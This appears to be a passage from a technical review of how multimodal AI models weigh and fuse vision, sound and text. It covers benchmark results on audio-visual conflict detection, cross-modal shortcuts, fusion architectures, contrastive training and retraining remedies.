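Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, varied the reliability of both inputs. Six open models estimated a marker's position from an image blurred to different degrees and a sentence giving a narrow or wide range. All six gave the image more weight in the cases where the formula does, but the increase was too small. On a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the ideal amount, they scored from 0.11 (Phi-4-multimodal) to 0.82 (Qwen3-VL-32B). The shortfall depends partly on how one models the range in the sentence. Treating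 it as a bell curve instead of a flat interval raises the two best models' scores to 0.99.

A model can give its inputs the correct weight on average without blending them. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so the models often copied the text and at other times read the image. In the block example, an observer who picked sight 80% of the time and touch 20% would also average 56 mm, but the individual answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 mm instead of 0.89 mm. A good test therefore has to measure the spread of the answers as well as their average.

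Xie and Alanwar also found that training can make a model ignore a reliable source. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, which controls a simulated robot arm using images and a written instruction. When the instruction was the only way to identify the task in training, the robot followed a swapped instruction 97% of the time. When the arrangement of objects had been enough to identify the task, it did so at most 1% of the time, even though the instruction was just as legible. Another robot model, π₀.₅, followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time in the second case, so the result depends on how developers train the model.

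### Matching sounds to their sources

Jia, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight*, ran an experiment similar to the ventriloquist experiment. Fifteen people wearing headphones looked at a photograph and clicked where a sound seemed to come from. In the conflict condition, a bark might come from the position of a cat while a dog appeared elsewhere in the picture. The table shows accuracy for medium-sized objects. IS3 is a model built to locate sounds in images.

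| Condition | People | IS3 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound comes from the matching object | 56.6% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| Sound comes from elsewhere, matching object in view | 39.5% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| No matching object in view | 35.3% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Blank grey image | 30.3% | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The comparison is unfair because people heard stereo sound, while IS3 received a single channel, which contains almost no information about direction. IS3 could only look for an object that might bark, so its failure in the conflict condition shows that it had no second channel, not that it combined sight and sound badly. Jia and colleagues also trained a stereo version, which located sounds better than chance in the conflict condition but did worse with a misleading object than with no matching object at all. With sound alone, it performed at chance.

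People also seem to use matching timing as evidence that signals share a source, and one model of human perception measures how closely two signals rise and fall together. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) tested the omni-modal model OmniVinci on videos with four actions and an added cue sound. The model had to identify which action happened during the sound. When the researchers moved the sound to a different action, the model chose the new correct answer in 23% to 29% of cases, about what guessing would give, and the old answer in 34% to 38%.

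### Noticing that something is wrong

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect conflict between sight and sound. It uses videos of accidents such as falls and crashes, with the soundtrack shifted by up to a few seconds, silenced or replaced with sound from another video. The table gives the share of correct judgments for two of the six models tested.

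| Change to the sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original clip | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed clip | Qwen3-Omni, original clip | Qwen3-Omni, changed clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted in time | 54.9% | 46.5% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Silenced | 100% | 13.4% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Replaced | 93.6% | 18.3% | 75.4% | 37.3% |

Qwen3-Omni labelled nearly every clip synchronised, so its perfect score on unshifted clips means little. Gemini's 46.5% score understates its sensitivity to timing, because a correct answer also had to identify whether the sound was early or late. It detected some shift in about two thirds of the shifted clips, but it also misclassified 45% of the unshifted ones.

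Most of the models described plausible sounds for silent videos. This is a cross-modal shortcut, in which a model infers the answer to a question about one modality from another. Ordinary question-answering tests with video and sound can miss it because the inferred answer is often correct, as when a model infers a thud from a video of a falling object.

*SyncRA* (2026) confirms the timing problem on 176 clips of talking faces. Versions of Qwen3-Omni labeled 97% to 99% of all clips as in sync, although the sound was two seconds early or late in half of them. The original model's answer probabilities were hardly more informative than its answers, so the failure wasn't simply a bias toward answering "in sync".

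Training can fix some of this. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on about 10,000 examples, including clips with altered timing, and its synchronisation score rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. On a separate set of videos, the gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 56.4%. Learning to detect shifted sound barely helped the model notice missing or replaced sound. It improved at those tasks only when the training included examples of them too. The model has no obvious equivalent of people's general sense that a film's soundtrack is "off".

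The McGurk effect shows that people also miss conflicts. Portillo López tested AV-HuBERT, a model that recognises speech from sound and lip movements, on 25 McGurk clips. Its output was "da" for 68% of them and "ba" for the rest, and its confidence in "da" was about as high as in its correct answers on normal clips. Portillo López concludes that the model fuses sound and sight more often than people do and lacks their variability. But with only 25 clips and 44 people, a gap as large as that between the model's 68% and people's 47.7% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The variability is also hard to compare, because it came from differences among 44 people and the model is a single system. A better comparison would follow *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, in which people also judged whether the voice and the face had a common cause.

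### From drawing to describing

The closest machine version of the restored-sight study is *Modal Aphasia* by Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025). They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in words. About 6% of the checked details were wrong in the drawings, compared with 45% in the descriptions. For a Harry Potter poster, the model drew Harry with a sword but described him holding a wand.

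Posters are common online and detailed descriptions of them are rare, so the model may have had less training in describing them. Aerni and colleagues recreated this imbalance in a controlled experiment. They trained two open models to draw 600 invented faces, each with its own name, but never to describe them. The models learned to draw the right hair, eyes and accessories for a name, but when asked about the same features in words, they did barely better than guessing.

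This resembles the patients' first test, when they could not yet apply to sight what they had learned by touch. The patients improved after a few days of ordinary life, but the open models had no such period of seeing and describing the same faces. A fairer test would give the models some unrelated faces with descriptions, then check whether they could describe the original 600. A model that can draw could also sketch the face first and describe the sketch. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting models visualise in this way while they reason.

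How well knowledge transfers depends on the concept and the direction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) removed a concept, such as scenes with four or more objects, from a model's training in either drawing or understanding images, but kept it in the other. Size, number and spatial relations transferred unevenly between the two directions. Touch data is slow to collect, so robotics researchers use transfer, training robots on images or other easily collected data to recognise objects by touch, according to the review *Representing Data in Robotic Tactile Perception* (2025).

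### Where people are a poor standard

A machine that matched people on all these tests would copy their mistakes. Software that transcribes a recorded "ba" as "da" because of the speaker's lips has made an error. AV-HuBERT's rate of 68% should therefore fall as close to zero as possible, not just to the human rate of 47.7%, as long as the software can still use lip movements to help it follow speech in a noisy room.

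People's estimates also drift towards the middle of the range they have recently seen, so they overestimate short lines and underestimate long ones. Ma and colleagues found the same drift in Llama-4 Maverick. This drift helps when the evidence is poor, because an extreme reading is then quite likely to be a mistake, but it only adds error if a model can read the length exactly.

Other human limits come from the body. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, 52.1% of people's clicks were within 6 degrees of the sound horizontally, but only 31.5% were vertically, as expected with an ear on each side of the head. The stereo-trained model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. There would be no reason to expect this pattern in a robot with one microphone above the other.

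The ideal observer, the calculation that makes the best use of the machine's own noisy inputs, is a better standard for weighing and combining signals. It also needs a prior suited to the task. A cinema viewer can sensibly assume that a voice belongs to the face on the screen, but a rescue robot that hears a shout from under rubble should assign a much lower prior probability to the shout coming from the nearest visible person.

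## How current models join images, sound and text

A language model first turns each token of text into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Most omni-modal models also convert pictures and sound into vectors of the same length, put those in one sequence with the text, and use the language model to process everything together.

### From a video clip to one sequence

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how an open model from Alibaba would process a video such as a ten-second clip in which a fish goes into a hot pan after four seconds.

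The soundtrack becomes 16,000 measurements per second, or 160,000 for the clip. A standard calculation then measures the sound's energy in each of 128 pitch bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 1,000 columns of 128 numbers. An audio encoder, a network with about 650 million parameters, condenses every eight columns into one vector, which gives 125 vectors that each cover 80 milliseconds.

The model samples frames from the video at a varying rate. A vision encoder with about 540 million parameters divides each frame into small square patches and turns them into vectors. In the usual design, a small network called a connector then maps the encoders' output into the language model's input space (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026).

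Qwen3-Omni also gives each vector three position numbers, for time, height and width. The time number rises by one every 80 milliseconds from the start of the clip, so the frame in which the fish lands and the sound vector for the first sizzle both get the number 50. When the language model compares two vectors, their positions affect the result only through the difference between their position numbers, and here the difference in time is zero. The language model then processes all the vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer.

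### Where sight and sound first meet

The two encoders in this design never exchange information, so images and sound cannot influence each other until the first layer of the language model. This arrangement is called late fusion.

Some recent models have no encoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that receives raw 48-by-48-pixel squares and 40-millisecond slices of raw sound. One matrix multiplication turns each square (6,912 numbers) into a vector, and another does the same for each slice of sound. In principle, this model could start combining sight and sound immediately.

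Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 1,000 recorded sentences, changed the accompanying picture and text, and measured how much the sound vectors changed in each layer. The vectors stayed nearly the same through the first 12 of 48 layers and then gradually diverged. In Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines, they hardly changed until the last of 42 layers. The early layers seem to have learned to work as separate encoders, although nobody designed them that way.

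In a second experiment, Harwath and colleagues had the model process text, picture and sound separately in its early layers before combining them. On OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions that each require both a picture and a recording, it was as accurate as when it processed them jointly from the start. This suggests that combining them late barely reduces accuracy, at least when timing doesn't matter. OmniBench uses still pictures, so it can't test whether combining them earlier would help a model match a sizzle to the moment when the fish lands in the pan.

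Gemma receives text first, then pictures, then sound, and each vector can draw only on earlier ones, so a sound cannot change how Gemma represents a picture at any layer. Gemma can combine the two only in the sound vectors or in the words of its answer.

Other developers combine images and sound before they reach the language model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, trained an encoder that uses a single set of weights for images, video and sound. The encoder receives each clip as alternating segments of images and sound, so each segment can influence the others inside it. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a compromise in which most of the encoder's layers process each frame and each stretch of sound separately, and special fusion layers let them interact.

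The encoder that Sun and colleagues trained does well at matching whole clips with written descriptions. On the VATEX test, its first choice was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 60.6% for Google's Gemini-Omni-Embedding. On another test, VALOR, it scored 68.5%, below the 73.4% of an older model, MiCo. Sharing weights lowered its accuracy on a standard image classification test by only a point, to 83.1%, compared with the image-only encoder it started from. But the rival models learned from different data, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain comes from joining the senses early. Measuring that would require training two models on the same data, one with a shared encoder and one with separate encoders.

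### Contrastive training

Most vision encoders in omni-modal models come from a method that OpenAI popularized in 2021 with CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

Suppose there are N pairs. Let s_ij be the similarity between picture i and caption j, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so that 1 means the same direction. The probability that the system picks the right caption for picture i is

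pᵢ = exp(k·s_ii) / (exp(k·s_i1) + … + exp(k·s_iN)),

where k is a scale that the system learns. The probability of picking the right picture for caption i, qᵢ, has the same form, with a sum over pictures instead of captions. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N + ln q₁ + … + ln q_N) / 2N.

Here are three pairs at an early point in training, with k set to 5.

| Picture | "Fish frying" | "Dog barking" | "Bell ringing" | Chance of the right caption |
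|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in a pan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Church bell | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 79% |

For the three captions, the chances of picking the right picture are 90%, 67% and 71%. The loss is 0.30, compared with 1.10 for guessing. The worst problem is the similarity of 0.5 between the dog picture and the bell caption. If training reduces it to 0.1, the chance of picking the right caption for the dog picture rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.20.

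A later method, SigLIP, asks a separate yes-or-no question about each of the nine combinations:

L = −(1/N) × the sum over all i and j of ln σ(y_ij(k·s_ij + b)),

where y_ij is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, b is a learned offset, and σ turns a number into a probability. With b at −2.5, the dog and the bell caption get 5 × 0.5 − 2.5 = 0, which means a 50% chance that they belong together. Qwen3-Omni's vision encoder started from a SigLIP model, and Sun and colleagues used the same loss for sound and video.

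### Linking sound to words through pictures

ImageBind, which Meta released in 2023, extended the idea to senses that never appeared together in training. Its developers paired pictures or video with captions, sounds, and readings of depth, heat and movement. Sounds were never paired with captions, but if a bark and the word "dog" both lie close to pictures of dogs, they should also lie close to each other.

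A sound and a caption can each match the same picture fairly well without matching each other. Suppose each has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the picture, which puts it about 46 degrees away. The sound and the caption could coincide, or they could lie on opposite sides of the picture, 91 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.02. If each has a similarity of 0.9 to the picture, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62.

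In results that Sun and colleagues collected, ImageBind matched recordings with descriptions correctly at the first attempt 9.3% of the time on the AudioCaps test and 6.0% on Clotho. GLAP, which was built specifically for sound and text, scored 41.7% and 19.4%. A picture is also a poor link between sound and text for anything that can't be seen, such as what somebody is saying or a siren around the corner.

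ImageBind achieves multisensory association only partly. It reduces each input to one vector, which can indicate that barking goes with dogs but not which of two dogs in view barked, or when.

### Separate regions and scarce pairs

Even after contrastive training, pictures and captions may occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. The three-pair example shows why training can leave this gap in place. If every similarity in the table falls by 0.3, matching pairs are much further apart, but the loss is still 0.30 because the formula for pᵢ depends only on differences between similarities. SigLIP's offset b can also compensate for a uniform shift.

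*OmniDrop* (2026) compares the similarity of three kinds of pairs in the language model's input space: two sound vectors, two video vectors, and one of each. If sound and video occupied separate regions, the mixed pairs would be less similar. Such a gap causes the most trouble in a search that ranks pictures and recordings in one list, since the wrong picture can outrank the right recording. Sun and colleagues found that similarity scores for sound and text fall on a different scale from those for pictures and text, so they rescale the sound scores before ranking. A language model can learn to work with separate regions, as it does with words from different languages.

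*OmniVinci* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, an extra loss that aligns the picture vector and the sound vector of the same clip. The resulting model also groups its inputs by time, yet it mostly failed to change its answer when researchers moved a cue sound to a different action. Aligning whole clips evidently doesn't teach a model to connect individual events.

Suitable training data is also hard to find. Sun and colleagues had 170 million pictures with text but only 42 million recordings with text and 30 million clips with both sound and picture. Video with sound made up 0.3 trillion of the about 2.5 trillion tokens in the main training stage of a more recent Alibaba model, described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026).

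Raw video is plentiful, but text identifying which object made each sound is scarce. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) mentions more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. Sun and colleagues generated the missing text by having the sound and picture of each clip captioned separately, then using a language model to merge the captions. Captioning them separately is sensible, because a captioner that receives only the sound can't guess it from the picture. But they also checked that the sound and picture were consistent. If this check removes clips in which the two disagree, it removes the examples that would teach a model not to assume that they match.

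### Habits inherited from text and pictures

Developers often build omni-modal models on top of systems that already process text and pictures, and the new models retain those systems' tendencies. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, the predecessor of Qwen3-Omni, to describe 500 clips, half of which had the soundtrack of another video.

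In every layer, most of the model's attention went to the words of the request. Sound received a large share in the first few layers and almost none afterwards, while video's share rose to between 20% and 40% in later layers. The model's descriptions of the sound scored 60% on the normal clips and 23% on the mismatched ones.

The model had recognised the sounds. When Selvakumar and colleagues translated its internal sound vectors directly into words, the words captured the real sounds with a score of 61.4%. In another experiment, they blocked the answer's words from drawing on the video in the model's last layers. The model then described mismatched sounds nearly as accurately as normal ones. This is strong evidence that the video suppresses information the model already has.

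They also compared the model with the vision-only system it was based on. About 85% of the words the model used for sounds were among the vision-only system's top three choices. That figure probably overstates the influence of the picture, because the vision-only system received the preceding words of the answer at each step and could predict "flying" after "helicopter" without the soundtrack.

Selvakumar and colleagues recommend training models on more balanced data and on clips with the wrong soundtrack. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on altered clips, and their results support this recommendation, though the model needed examples of each kind of alteration. Blocking the video is useful for diagnosis, but it prevents the model from combining the picture with sound or text.

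### Keeping sound and picture in step

Many video models number frames in order, regardless of the actual time between them. The frame eight seconds into a video is then number 8 if the model samples one frame per second and number 32 if it samples four, while the sound at that moment has some other number. Sun and colleagues label both frames and sound with the actual time in seconds. Qwen3-Omni also uses actual time, measured in 80-millisecond steps.

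This caused a new problem in long videos. Qwen3.5-Omni has one time number for every 160 milliseconds, so a 400-second video uses 2,500 of them. At one frame per second, the video has only 400 frames, so most of the numbers have no picture. Qwen Team found that such sparse numbering made the model worse at understanding events far apart in time. It also required training videos at many frame rates. To address this, the team wrote the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each piece of video and at random intervals in the sound. According to Qwen Team, this makes the input slightly longer but the timing more precise.

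Time labels alone don't enable a model to detect a delay. Qwen3-Omni failed to detect two-second shifts in the *SyncRA* test, even though they span 25 steps in its numbering and were therefore present in the input. The model apparently had not learned to use this discrepancy, which fits its large improvement after Wen and colleagues trained it on shifted sound.

The frame rate limits how well a model can follow faster events. A model that receives one frame per second can't read lips, however accurately it labels the frames. *OmniEncoder* (2026) describes an encoder that takes in 25 frames per second together with the sound.

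### What compression throws away

High frame rates produce many vectors, which take a lot of computation to process, so developers discard some before they reach the language model. *OmniFocus* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about everyday videos. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni with 7 billion parameters. The last column covers questions about which events in sound and picture go together.

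| Method | Vectors kept | All questions | Matching events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Random choice | 25% | 58.0% | 40.8% |
| OmniZip | 25% | 57.7% | 42.0% |
| OmniFocus | 25% | 59.4% | 46.6% |

OmniZip uses the sound to decide which parts of the clip keep the most vectors. Overall, it did no better than discarding vectors at random. A quiet moment can contain the visual detail the question is about, such as a hand turning down the burner.

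OmniFocus rates the sound and the picture separately by how well each part matches the question. Within each part, it keeps some vectors because they resemble the other modality and some because they differ from the rest of their own. This preserved most of the ability to match events, but with three quarters of the vectors removed, the model ran only 1.32 times as fast, which saves about a quarter of the time. The selection also depends on the question, so a follow-up question may need information that was removed.

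*OmniEncoder* instead describes an encoder that processes sound and picture together at 25 frames per second before it reduces the main picture vectors to two frames per second. It keeps the sound vectors and a separate set of motion vectors at the full rate. Because the joint processing comes first, a remaining picture vector can contain information about a sound that occurred between two of the remaining frames.

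Some information is lost even earlier, such as the direction of a sound in a single-channel recording. Qwen3.8-Omni has a third encoder for multichannel recordings, which preserves the differences in loudness and timing between channels. For long videos, Qwen Team also offers tools that give the model a written summary and let it load parts of the original as needed. No detail has to be discarded permanently, but the model has to detect that the summary is missing something.

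### What developers disclose

The most detailed descriptions cover models in Alibaba's Qwen series and Google's open Gemma series. The Qwen Team reports the encoders, the amounts of training data and the order of training for Qwen3.8-Omni. The team first trained each encoder separately to work with a fixed language model, then trained everything together. For the Gemma 4 models that have encoders, Google DeepMind instead kept the encoders fixed while the language model learned to use them.

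Google publishes model cards, or "simple, structured overviews", for its commercial Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that the model accepts text, images, sound and video, up to a million tokens in total, and has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* card describes a transformer with "native multimodal support", trained on sound and video with captions at several levels of detail.

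Google DeepMind calls the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, although some of its models have separate, fixed encoders and the 12-billion-parameter model has none. You therefore can't tell from the word "native" where a model first combines sight and sound.

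## Do models use both what they see and what they hear?

A model can receive sound and pictures together and still base its answers on only one of them. Wen and colleagues put their questions about video and sound to GPT-5.5 through an interface that, by accident, passed on the frames but not the soundtrack. One clip showed a man falling, with the sound delayed by 2.4 seconds. GPT-5.5 answered that "the audio and video appear to be synchronized" and put any offset at less than about 0.2 seconds, without indicating that it had received no sound.

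Scores on multiple-choice tests can hide the same problem. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checked WorldSense, a set of questions about videos with sound, and found that models could answer 14.4% of the questions from the wording alone, 14.2% from the sound alone and 15.7% from the picture alone. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these figures presumably count only questions that models get right reliably. Between 16% and 44% of the questions don't require both senses, depending on how much the three groups overlap. The exact share also depends on which models are tested.

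After Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to notice when sound was out of sync with the picture, its score for judging synchronisation more than doubled, but its WorldSense score stayed at 50.3%. Its score on DailyOmni, a similar test, fell from 68.2% to 67.9%. Neither test is a good measure of whether a model compares the picture with the soundtrack.

### One clip, four controls

Suppose a clip shows a china plate sliding off a worktop and dropping out of view, and the soundtrack contains a crash. A model is asked, "Judging by the sound, what happened to the plate?" and must choose whether it broke, bounced, landed on something soft, or was caught. The model correctly answers that it broke, but it may have guessed from the picture, because china plates usually break when they fall.

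One control is to remove the sound or the picture. If the model does as well on many clips without the soundtrack, the sound added nothing to its score. Testing it without the picture, and then with only the question, shows how much it gets from the sound and from the question's wording. But an unchanged score without the soundtrack doesn't prove that the model ignores sound, because a missing soundtrack doesn't contradict the picture. The model might use sound when it has some and fall back on the picture when it doesn't.

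Replacing the crash on the soundtrack with the clatter of a plastic plate creates a contradiction, and the right answer becomes "it bounced". A model that still answers "it broke" is taking a cross-modal shortcut.

Researchers can also ask the same question using sound, text and pictures. They could play the crash and ask the model to choose among four written descriptions, then among four pictures, and then reverse the roles. A model that matches the crash to the word "broke" but not to a picture of a broken plate recognises the sound without connecting it to how the event looks.

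The last control uses shapes and sounds with no familiar meaning, so knowing what usually happens to dishes doesn't help. A grey disc drops behind a grey bar, a tone plays, and the question is whether the tone came before or after the disc disappeared.

### With and without the soundtrack

*AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 5,864 items in 14 tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), averaged 57.2%. Six people who tried a subset of the tasks averaged 92.6%. For some tasks, the researchers also ran the models without sound.

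| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound | Qwen2.5-Omni, no sound | Qwen2.5-Omni, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a video | 71.4 | 73.9 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| Mark the object making the sound | 27.5 | 39.1 | 12.8 | 19.4 |
| Mark the object a sentence refers to | 40.6 | 35.1 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Judge unfamiliar shapes and sounds together | 6.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 21.1 |

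The two marking tasks measure how well the model's box overlaps the right one. The others give the percentage of correct answers.

On ordinary questions about videos, which were supposed to involve both sight and sound, adding the soundtrack helped Gemini answer about 12 more questions correctly out of 469 and Qwen about three more. Both models improved much more when the task was to find the object making the sound, so they can connect sight and sound to some extent. But with the soundtrack, Gemini got worse at marking the object a sentence referred to, and an older open model, Video-LLaMA 2, fell from 64.4% to 44.2% on the ordinary questions.

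### The same question in text, pictures and sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,220 four-choice questions in six versions each, 61,320 in total, with the prompt in one modality and the options in another. The questions cover recognition, position and movement, order and counting, language, and general knowledge such as films and singers. With the prompt removed, accuracy was 25.1%, which is chance level. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 70.6% and people 91.5%.

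| Prompt and options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, then text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text, then pictures | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Sound, then text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text, then sounds | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Picture, then sounds | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Sound, then pictures | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |

In the table, Gemini's score drops from 88.6% to 60.8% when the prompt is a picture and the options change from text to sound. It drops from 79.8% to 58.9% when the options are pictures and the prompt changes from text to sound. The average loss is 24 percentage points, compared with about five for people. Part of the loss may occur because four recordings are harder to compare than four short phrases, but that can't explain the loss when only the prompt is sound.

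Individual errors resemble the plate example. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched a recording of a didgeridoo to the right word but not to the right picture. Qwen2.5-Omni reversed its answer about which way a vehicle was moving when the options changed from text to sound.

Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini models the picture and the sound together, with answer options in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8%, about one point more than with the picture alone. Either input is enough to find the answer in this test, so the second is mainly a backup. If the sound had been as informative on the questions the model missed with the picture alone as it was overall, adding it could have raised the score by about eight points. But hard questions are probably hard in both modalities, so the possible gain was smaller. More worryingly, adding the sound lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 85.2% to 79.8%, even though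 the sound supported the same answer as the picture.

### Shapes and tones without a story

PriSe, the extension to AVI-Bench, has 2,090 items with little familiar meaning, which test judgments of properties such as colour, volume, texture and geometry. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model also passed a checking question, such as whether it could hear any sound.

| Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
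|---|---|---|
| Sounds only | 29.5% | 86.1% |
| Pictures only | 62.7% | 92.3% |
| Sounds and pictures | 16.5% | 90.6% |

The checking question makes guessing less rewarding, but it isn't the main reason for the low scores. Without it, Gemini would have scored 39.4%, 63.8% and 18.6%.

Gemini's poor judgment of sounds is enough to explain most of its low score of 16.5% on the joint items, so that score may not reflect a failure to combine the senses. Suppose each joint item requires one judgment about a sound and one about a picture. A model that gets these right 29.5% and 62.7% of the time, as Gemini does, would get both right on 18.5% of the items, even if it combined them perfectly. The same calculation predicts 7% for Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 21%. The comparison is rough because the joint items are different questions, but it gives no sign of a separate problem with combining the senses.

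### When the picture and the sound disagree

In tests by Wen and colleagues, models got some of their lowest scores on clips whose soundtracks had been swapped or silenced. Larger models did not always do better. MiMo-V2.5, an open model with 311 billion parameters, recognised only 2.1% of silenced clips as silent, while Ming-Omni 2.0, a third of its size, recognised 54.9%. Models rarely made the opposite error of denying sounds that were really there.

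The wording of the prompt may have made the results for silent clips look worse. The prompt was "describe the audio you hear in this video", which implies that there is audio. A model might describe a sound in response even if it could have correctly answered "Is there any sound?" The prompt for clips with swapped sound was more neutral, asking what the model saw and what it heard. The six models still scored only 5% to 37% on those clips, so the wording can't fully explain the poor results.

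Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, found a way to measure how much each modality influences an answer. To apply it to the plate, add a second clip in which a plastic plate falls and clatters, then combine both pictures with both soundtracks. For each of the four combinations, calculate

m = ln p(broke) − ln p(bounced),

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. A positive m means that it prefers "broke". An imaginary model might produce these values:

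| | Soundtrack: crash | Soundtrack: clatter |
|---|---|---|
| Picture: china plate | 3 | 1 |
| Picture: plastic plate | −1 | −3 |

Changing the soundtrack lowers m by 2 in both rows, so the audio effect E_A is 2. Changing the picture lowers it by 4 in both columns, so the image effect E_V is 4. The Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total:

SI = |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

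For a question about sound, it should be zero. This imaginary model answers correctly for both original clips and wrongly for both mixed clips. It would get full marks on a test that used only natural clips.

Ma and Lin applied the method to videos of musicians, with questions such as whether a cello can be heard. The index was close to one half in models built on Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o 2.6, so the picture influenced answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did. Ordinary further training didn't lower the index, which makes sense because a model that identifies the cello by sight gets the same reward as one that identifies it by ear.

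### Where the sound gets lost

These failures could have several causes. A model may be bad at recognising sounds, or it may recognise them but let the picture override them. It may also handle each modality well but fail to relate the two, for instance in time. Biased training data could produce any of these faults, so it is not really a rival explanation.

Testing a model on sound alone can reveal weak hearing, because there is no picture to distract it. In the AVI-Bench tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.0% when it had to name several sounds in one recording, compared with 86.3% for people, so its hearing must be part of the problem. It scored 59.4% on the equivalent task with pictures.

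Weak hearing is only part of the problem in smaller models, which also fail to describe some sounds they recognise internally. Selvakumar and colleagues found this gap in Qwen2.5-Omni, and it also appeared in two other models. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% for its internal representations and 22.1% for its descriptions, while VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

These pairs of numbers probably exaggerate the gap, because the internal score measures only how many of the real sounds appear among the words decoded from the network, while a description's score also drops for invented sounds. The decoded words were also fairly coarse. They often named a source, such as a drill, less consistently an action, and rarely a quality, such as the style of music.

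The blocking experiment doesn't depend on that comparison. Blocking also improved the two other models' descriptions of mismatched sounds, though less in MiniCPM-o. In Qwen2.5-Omni, blocking the sound on normal clips lowered the accuracy of sound descriptions by only about 10%, because the model could infer most of what it needed from the picture.

The picture doesn't always influence models more than the sound, however. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) studied captions that nine open models wrote for 300 videos. Before writing each word, a model scores every candidate. The researchers split the chosen word's score into contributions from the picture, the sound, the request and the text so far, plus an unattributed remainder.

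In Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 billion parameters, the picture contributed 41% of the score for words naming the source of a sound, such as "baby", and the sound contributed 5%. For words naming the sound itself, such as "crying", the picture contributed 26% and the sound 9%. When the picture and the soundtrack came from different events, the sound contributed more than the picture to the score for words naming the heard event in most of the nine models.

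This is compatible with what Selvakumar and colleagues found, because Cascone and colleagues analysed only words that the models wrote. Models often don't name a sound that conflicts with the picture, but when they do, they usually get the word from the soundtrack. The percentages also show where the model read the information, which may not be where it came from. A picture vector can contain information from an earlier sound, so the sound's real contribution may be larger.

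### Retraining on mixed clips

If models rely mostly on the picture because of their training data, changing the data should help even if the network's design stays the same. Ma and Lin tested this by combining real pictures and sounds in new ways. In the plate example, a crash would get the label "broke" with either picture, and a clatter would get "bounced". Each picture appears equally often with each answer, so a model can't use the picture to predict the label. When a question is about the picture, the labels follow the picture instead.

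Training on 6,176 examples took about three hours on four processors. On held-out questions, the Shortcut Index fell 60%, from 0.559 to 0.224. The model also came to rely more on the picture when the question was about the picture, so it had learned to follow the question rather than simply to ignore images. This is the best evidence that training data causes much of the shortcut, at least in small models.

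Simpler remedies were less effective. When the researchers removed one modality from some examples, or trained the model to report a mismatch, the index stayed about twice as high as with the full method. Reinforcement learning with a judge that scored the model's descriptions of its input even increased the influence of the picture.

Written answers improved less. On mixed clips in the development set, the model's answers matched the sound 43% of the time before training and about 61% after. These were yes-or-no questions, so always giving the same answer would match the sound about half the time. On the set-aside questions, the gain was 13.7 points. Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary mistakes in recognising sounds, since the original model was right only 61.5% of the time even when picture and sound agreed.

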